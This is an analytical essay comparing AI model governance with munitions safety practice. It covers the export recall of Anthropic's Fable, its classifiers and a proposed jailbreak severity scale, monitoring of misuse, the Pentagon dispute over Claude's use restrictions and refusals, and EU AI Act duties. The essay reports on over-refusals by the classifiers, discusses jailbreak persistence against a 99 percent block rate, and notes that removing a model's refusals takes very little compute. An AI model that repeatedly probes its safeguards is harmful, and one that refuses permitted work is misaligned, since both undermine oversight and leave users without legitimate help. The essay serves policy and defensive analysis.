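An Army supply point identifies who may draw ammunition before issuing any, but Fable's users could open an account without proving their citizenship. Just Security had warned of this difficulty. Export rules assume specific transfers between known parties, and the same information may need a license for one recipient but not another.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quicker than checking passports, but it would not have complied with the order, because it would have missed foreign citizens in the United States and anyone who disguised their location. According to Just Security, companies can face civil penalties for an unlawful export even if a user tricked them. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to shut off too many people rather than risk a partial block.

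Verification on this scale would have taken time even with good software. Anthropic refers to hundreds of millions of users. Suppose it had to check 200 million people, software settled 99 percent of the cases, and staff spent five minutes on each of the rest. Those 2 million cases would take 1,000 reviewers about four working weeks, longer than the order lasted. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a company that has allowed anonymous access would find it hard to identify its users in an afternoon.

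Anthropic also had to disable Mythos because, although it had vetted the roughly 200 member organizations, it did not know the citizenship of every employee who used the model. The order even covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom Rozenshtein thought might be needed to fix the problem. Lutnick addressed this on June 26 by approving organizations instead of individuals and exempting their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

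So selective control was possible, but only after the government chose a category that Anthropic could check. During the ban, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect nationality data, which would make another order based on nationality easier to carry out. But a government might instead exclude people by employer, profession or location, and a developer cannot collect every detail that an order might depend on in advance without intruding heavily on its customers' privacy.

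### A recall in under five hours

On a Friday evening, Anthropic cut off Fable's users about four hours and forty minutes after receiving the letter. The Army can also send a suspension notice around the world quickly, but each depot and unit then has to receive it, find the right lot and set the shells aside. Anthropic's customers did not have to do anything and could not keep using the model if they disagreed, so in this respect a hosted model is easier to recall than any munition.

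Only the final step was fast. Officials had already spent much of the day asking for a voluntary withdrawal, and the recall began only when they used a legal power that Anthropic chose not to fight in court. The recall also left users with whatever they had obtained from Fable since June 9, including any harmful programs the model had written.

Recalls can also do harm, and some of the people harmed by this one were trying to prevent attacks. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a group of security executives who wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The withdrawal of Mythos also weakened allied countries' cyber defenses, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When the Army suspends one lot of shells, a unit can usually fire shells from another.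 Fable's customers were in effect all using the same lot, and although they could switch to Opus 4.8, it was less capable.

Being able to recall a model in hours makes a mistaken release less dangerous, because officials can act before they are certain. It could also encourage them to act on thin evidence. Turning Fable off took less than five hours, but getting permission to restore it took 18 days. The Army investigates a suspended lot to decide whether to release it, but Anthropic had no published test to meet before it could turn Fable back on.

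### Fable's classifiers

Fable's classifiers examine both what a user asks and what the model produces, and they pass risky requests to Opus 4.8. Deciding what counts as risky is difficult because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. After restoring Fable, Anthropic published the four categories it trains the classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
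| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit this work to users it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
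| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a safety margin. A classifier will always make some mistakes near its cutoff, so the company moved the cutoff to block even requests it considers probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. For Fable, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier release and accepted that this would annoy people with legitimate requests.

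The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifier usually gains something that was probably harmless, much as a shell that lands just outside its target area may still fall within the range's empty safety zone. Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable reported by June 30 as minor in this sense, as distinct from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous task, and universal ones.

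Users immediately noticed that Fable's filters stopped harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives the question "What is protein?" as an example, and describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Anthropic later narrowed its biology filter so that it would stop far fewer harmless requests. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Fable's classifier handed the conversation to Opus 4.8 after a request for research on jailbreaks.

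Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the Amazon researchers' technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the few cases where it still works, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

A 99 percent block rate gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^100). Repeated attempts would also give Anthropic more chances to notice the user, so the attacker's actual chance depends on how good Anthropic's monitoring is. The block rate also covers only the reported technique, and an attacker can look for another. As Resilient Cyber explains it, a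 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology shows that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible attack.

An important part of Anthropic's case in June was its argument that it could detect successful jailbreaks and shut them down. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of a conversation after each of its answers. Since June, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. On Fable, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger model classified as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

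Even a 1 percent false positive rate creates a lot of work. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, the method would flag 78 of them at these rates, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Claude therefore also gives each flagged conversation a priority score so that reviewers can start with the most serious.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The June dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no common way to measure it. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with four axes.

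| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The model gives expert-level help that could have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on one software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
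| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may raise the result if the calculation seems to understate the danger, for example because a fix will take a long time, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists a public prompt that disables safeguards for many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and an example of a common database attack copied from tutorials as CJS-0.

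If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates it CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that reliably produced textbook information could score points for being broad, easy and public, although it gave attackers nothing new.

The rule also makes the comparison with other tools decisive. If Anthropic's test results are right, the Amazon researchers' technique would probably get zero for capability gain, so the finding that led to a worldwide shutdown would rate CJS-0. Sacks's description of a cyber weapon would imply a much higher level. The scale gives the two sides a more specific question, but they would still need a tester they both trusted.

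Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the severity scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, because a lower rating makes the developer look better. They propose that an independent organization receive reports, grade them and coordinate fixes. Anthropic did open a reporting channel for Fable that does not require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement and lets them share their findings with other affected developers.

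Security teams learned the limits of severity scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organizations used its scores to decide which flaws to fix first, even though the base score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected computer is. Resilient Cyber expects the same problem with jailbreaks. A jailbreak is far more serious when the model can control a company's production systems than when the same model runs a customer service chatbot, but none of the four axes measures what the model is connected to.

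### When other tools can do the same

To illustrate capability gain, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model being able to find the Log4Shell flaw at different times. The flaw, made public in December 2021, was in a logging program that a huge number of other programs use, and it let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers.

| When the model finds Log4Shell | What other tools can do | Result |
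|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find it | Capability gain is above zero, so the other axes count too |
| Today | Every scanner detects it, and it is well known | Capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak rates CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both rows. The rating changes because attackers no longer need the model to find the flaw.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a shell that could kill its crew is a catastrophic hazard even if every other army owns identical shells. The danger to the crew comes from the shell beside them, so removing it removes that danger. But withdrawing one model that can find Log4Shell would leave attackers with all the other tools that can find it. Capability gain, meaning what a model adds to what other available tools can do, is therefore the right measure for deciding whether to withdraw that model. It does not measure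 the total danger people face from all the available tools.

The example also combines two changes that can happen at different times. Since 2021, attackers have gained tools that find Log4Shell, and defenders have fixed many of the programs that contained it. But shortly after the flaw became public, attackers knew about it while many servers were still unprotected. A jailbreak that merely identified the flaw then would have added very little, so it could have rated CJS-0 during the most dangerous period. The weapons standard would treat the two changes separately, because fixing servers makes a mishap less likely but doesn't make the worst possible mishap less severe.

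### Does each release lower the bar for the next?

If a developer may release any ability that other models already have, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem when they compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, and it is more immediate for jailbreaks of hosted models. Suppose a jailbreak lets Fable find flaws that no other public model can. It might rate CJS-3. If a less careful competitor then releases a model that finds the same flaws for anyone who asks, the jailbreak's rating falls to CJS-0, although Anthropic has fixed nothing and attackers have more help than before.

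A developer's earlier releases can also lower the standard its next model has to meet, by supplying much of the evidence that the new model adds little. Of the eight models that Anthropic found could reproduce Fable's exploit demonstration, five were its own earlier releases. The comparison would have held without them, since two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7 could also reproduce it.

Anthropic replies that blocking an ability everyone already has mainly hurts defenders. If several public models can find a flaw, an attacker whom Fable refuses can use another model, while a programmer who relies on Fable may leave the flaw unfixed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives a related reason for letting thresholds move. Defenders patch old flaws and new ones appear, so an ability that seems advanced today may later become a routine part of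 defense. With a fixed threshold, developers could keep blocking tools long after those tools became more useful for defense than attack.

Export law already makes some allowance for this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can loosen a control when buyers can get a comparable item abroad. But foreign supply does not have to determine whether a control is loosened, and it did not for Clinton's controls on encryption.

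The reply works best for software flaws, which defenders can fix once they find them. It is weaker for help with biological weapons, because no equivalent patch can make people immune to a new disease. It also does not justify every use of an existing ability. Anthropic recognizes this by basing only part of its policy on what competitors offer. Its classifiers are supposed to block requests for ransomware and physical sabotage whether or not another model would help.

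To account for the gradual rise, assessors could score each jailbreak twice, against the tools available today and against those available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2025. Log4Shell would still get zero for capability gain on both scores, since scanners could detect it long before that date. A jailbreak that gave the public Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits would keep a high second score even after ten companies sold the same ability. That score would not be a good reason to shut down one of the ten, but it could justify government help for the volunteers who have to fix the flaws, or a rule that applied to all ten companies.

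## The Pentagon, Anthropic and who answers for a model

The Commerce Department issued its June export order because it feared what foreigners might do with Anthropic's models. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in court by then over the American military's use of the models. They disagreed about whether the developer that trains a model or the department that buys it should decide how the military may use it. This question hardly arises for a shell, because the Army owns the shell once it accepts delivery, and a named official signs for the remaining risk.

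### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. That July, it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

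According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated how much AI could do with information about Americans.

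On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it.

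Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorized a ban that broad. On March 3, Hegseth signed a formal designation under two procurement laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Claude.

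According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that under one of the two laws behind the designation, a contractor could still use Claude as a tool to write software for a national security system. Under that reading, Claude could not be part of the system itself.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge each law in a different court. It won in California on August 27. On September 25, it lost two to one before a federal appeals court in Washington, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

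| | California ruling | Appeals ruling in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes, in effect, because the law is aimed at covert attacks | No |
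| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation |

The Pentagon's technical case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither. Once Claude Gov is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To replace it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

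The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, replied that many software suppliers could try the same with an update. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company. Lin found that stating contract terms openly and defending them in the press did not make a company a likely saboteur.

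Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Munitions practice is meant to avoid this conflict of interest by giving decisions about the worst risks to someone other than the manager responsible for cost and schedule.

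### A vendor's influence as a risk

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority of the appeals judges in Washington read the 2018 law. To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skillfully, and to "deny" a function can mean declining to allow it. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates a product in a way that denies a function because it trains Claude to decline some tasks. The majority reached its result without relying on a kill switch. It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but considered them irrelevant.

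The remaining objection was that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic will train each of them. On this view, a vendor's continuing influence over its model can be a security risk even if the vendor is honest and has no remote access.

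The majority also relied on two events. Claude had refused some government requests, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Neither event is strong evidence about Claude Gov. The refusals that the government cited most often in California occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in that operation.

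Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion by deception, because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority was right that training gives a developer lasting influence, but this is true of every developer. Anthropic was unusual in having announced two uses it would not support. The ruling could therefore encourage other developers to keep quiet about what their models can't safely do, which is information the buyer of a weapon needs.

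The courts disagreed about Hegseth's motives, and the wording of the two laws does not explain why. Lin relied partly on Hegseth's public post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and on Michael's complaint that the company had become hostile in the press. In the government's favor, Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without punishment, and Hegseth acted only when the company refused the contract term.

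Both rulings stood in late November, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

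### After delivery

Claude Gov is closer to a delivered shell than Michael's memo suggested.

| | Shell in Army hands | Claude Gov on a Pentagon system | Claude on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The Army | Nobody can change a deployed version; Anthropic trains the next one and the Pentagon approves it | Anthropic |
| Who can see how people use it? | The Army | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic, in most cases |
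| Who can withdraw it? | The Army | The Pentagon | Anthropic |
| Who decides what it refuses to do? | Nobody, since a shell cannot refuse | Anthropic, through training | Anthropic, through training and classifiers |

The main difference between Claude Gov and a shell is that Claude Gov can refuse a request, and this matters more because models improve so quickly. The Army can fire a shell decades after buying it. The Pentagon could also keep one version of Claude for decades, but it would soon be far behind anyone using newer models. So it has to keep going back to the developer, who decides each time what the new model should refuse.

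Armies test a sample from every new lot of shells before accepting it, and the Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model serve the same purpose. If a new version wrongly refused one military request in 100,000, testers would need to send it about 300,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one such refusal. Software could send that many, but the result would mean little unless the requests resembled those of a real operation. More tests of the same kind would not reveal a refusal that occurred only in a situation no tester had imagined.

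Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, raised this worry at the hearing in May when she called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry is a good reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly rather than single one out.

### Who should have the last word?

The case for Pentagon control is that commanders answer to elected officials for what they do in war, and their soldiers may die if equipment fails. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If that is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for a company executive to answer the phone, a condition no army would accept when buying shells.

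The Pentagon could also reasonably worry about future restrictions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government.

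Anthropic can reply that manufacturers are supposed to state the limits of their products. The Army wants a propellant's maker to specify the temperatures at which it burns safely. If Anthropic's tests show that Claude isn't reliable enough to choose human targets, then its prohibition resembles an operational design domain, the description of safe operating conditions that Khlaaf recommended. Anthropic put the restriction in its contract, where the Pentagon could plan around it, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

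This reply is weaker on surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information than its user intended, but it objected mainly to what the government could do with a model that worked well. That objection is a judgment about civil liberties, and an AI developer has no special technical knowledge of those. The developer can still decline to take part, as other sellers can.

Anthropic therefore has a strong claim to name the uses for which Claude is unreliable and to refuse to sell it for them, but a much weaker claim to approve individual operations once the Pentagon depends on it. The Pentagon is entitled to choose another supplier, as Lin acknowledged, but this does not justify describing a company that openly declines a contract term as a threat to national security.

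Giving the Pentagon the final decision on how a model is used does not remove the hazard. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but that does not show that the concerns were unfounded. An "all lawful uses" clause settles who may decide to use a model. Under munitions practice, an official would also have to examine the model's failures in that use and sign for the remaining risk.

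### Do commercial models lower military standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf, who led the Codex analysis, and Myers West argue that commercial models are weakening this discipline. Cold War analysts of nuclear systems helped establish how much risk society would tolerate from dangerous technology, and engineers still judge defense systems against such thresholds. Governments have not agreed on any for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies and AI safety organizations have set their own looser standards instead, and have justified them by citing an arms race and speculative threats to human existence.

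Khlaaf and Myers West call it "safety revisionism" when developers replace established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives. A developer might describe a model as safe because it refuses to help build weapons and did well on a set of tests. An engineer who certifies a weapon would ask how often it fails in its intended use and whether that rate is low enough. Khlaaf and Myers West want models in military systems to meet the same thresholds as the other components.

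Their argument supports Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons. It also counts against selling Claude for much of the military work that Anthropic was willing to support. For example, a model that misreads an intelligence report could cause a strike on the wrong building, even if a person gives the final order.

Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that it already has rules for this purpose. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and, for most new autonomous weapons, reviews by senior officials before development and again before use. These requirements apply to the whole weapon, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by using a commercial model, and a weapon whose model is too unreliable should fail its tests.

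This is a good answer for a drone that a model steers to its target. But the directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons, such as a program that summarizes intelligence or suggests targets to an analyst. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive, whereas it could not have changed a contract with Anthropic without Anthropic's agreement. MIL-STD-882E covers more kinds of system, but it does not suit trained models or systems without a designated function. The existing rules would probably be enough for a weapon with a narrow job if the Pentagon applied them strictly to every new version of the model.

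### Four parties in civilian use

An army can at least put the people who buy, maintain and use a weapon under one chain of command, but in civilian life these roles often belong to separate organizations. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software company retrains it on medical texts, and a hospital installs the result. A doctor asks the model what dose to give a patient. The model gives a figure ten times too high, and the patient dies.

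All four parties contributed to the accident, and each has an excuse. The developer never tested the model for this use. The software company did not create the original model and cannot explain everything the model learned. The hospital relied on the software company's tests, and the doctor had a busy ward and a tool that had been right every time before. A court may eventually divide the blame, but before the accident nobody had the duty to consider the whole arrangement and the power to stop it.

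The division is less severe with a hosted model, because the developer can still fix or withdraw it and the hospital can stop using it. Whoever retrained an open-weight model may be a company that has since closed, or an anonymous account on a file-sharing site.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The European Union's AI Act (2024) deals with this by assigning duties by role. The heaviest fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer, which uses a system in its work, has fewer. Another company can take over as the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

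If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants and sells it to employers, it becomes the provider of that tool, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The chatbot's original provider has to give the company information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. This rule partly restores the fixed purpose that hazard analysis needs, because the company that chooses the purpose has to assess the risks.

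A different test applies to the underlying model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties as provider then cover only the modification.

This exempts the many small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it measures computing power, and a change that uses very little can make a model much more dangerous. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models to restore the missing biology knowledge, they used roughly 0.05 percent as much computing power as the original training. Removing a model's refusals can take even less. Somebody who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and republishes it would therefore almost never become its provider under this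 test.

The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At a hospital, these people could notice a bad answer and overrule it, but the Act does not require them to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the Pentagon's.

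The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) comes closer to military risk acceptance. Developers that sign it agree to set criteria for the severe risks they will accept, check each of their most capable models against those criteria, and make particular managers responsible for the risks. But each company writes its own criteria, and the code has no equivalent of the Pentagon's requirement that users consent to the worst risks.

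### Safety teams and auditors

Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. These steps carry out a voluntary accord the companies signed with Trump in September. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

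These measures could make it harder for a company to overlook a hazard. A safety team can advise against a release, and an auditor can report that managers ignored the team, but neither job involves accepting the risk. An auditor who approved a release would lose some independence, because the next audit would have to judge the auditor's own decision.

The EU code assigns responsibility to managers, but neither it nor the White House commitments, as Reuters describes them, requires one named person to sign for the risk of a particular model. A company could give that duty to its chief executive, who has the power to stop a release. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue, which would recreate the conflict of interest that munitions practice tries to avoid. A military official has to sign for the risk beforehand, while courts can hold a company responsible only after an accident,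 as California is asking one to do in its lawsuit against OpenAI.
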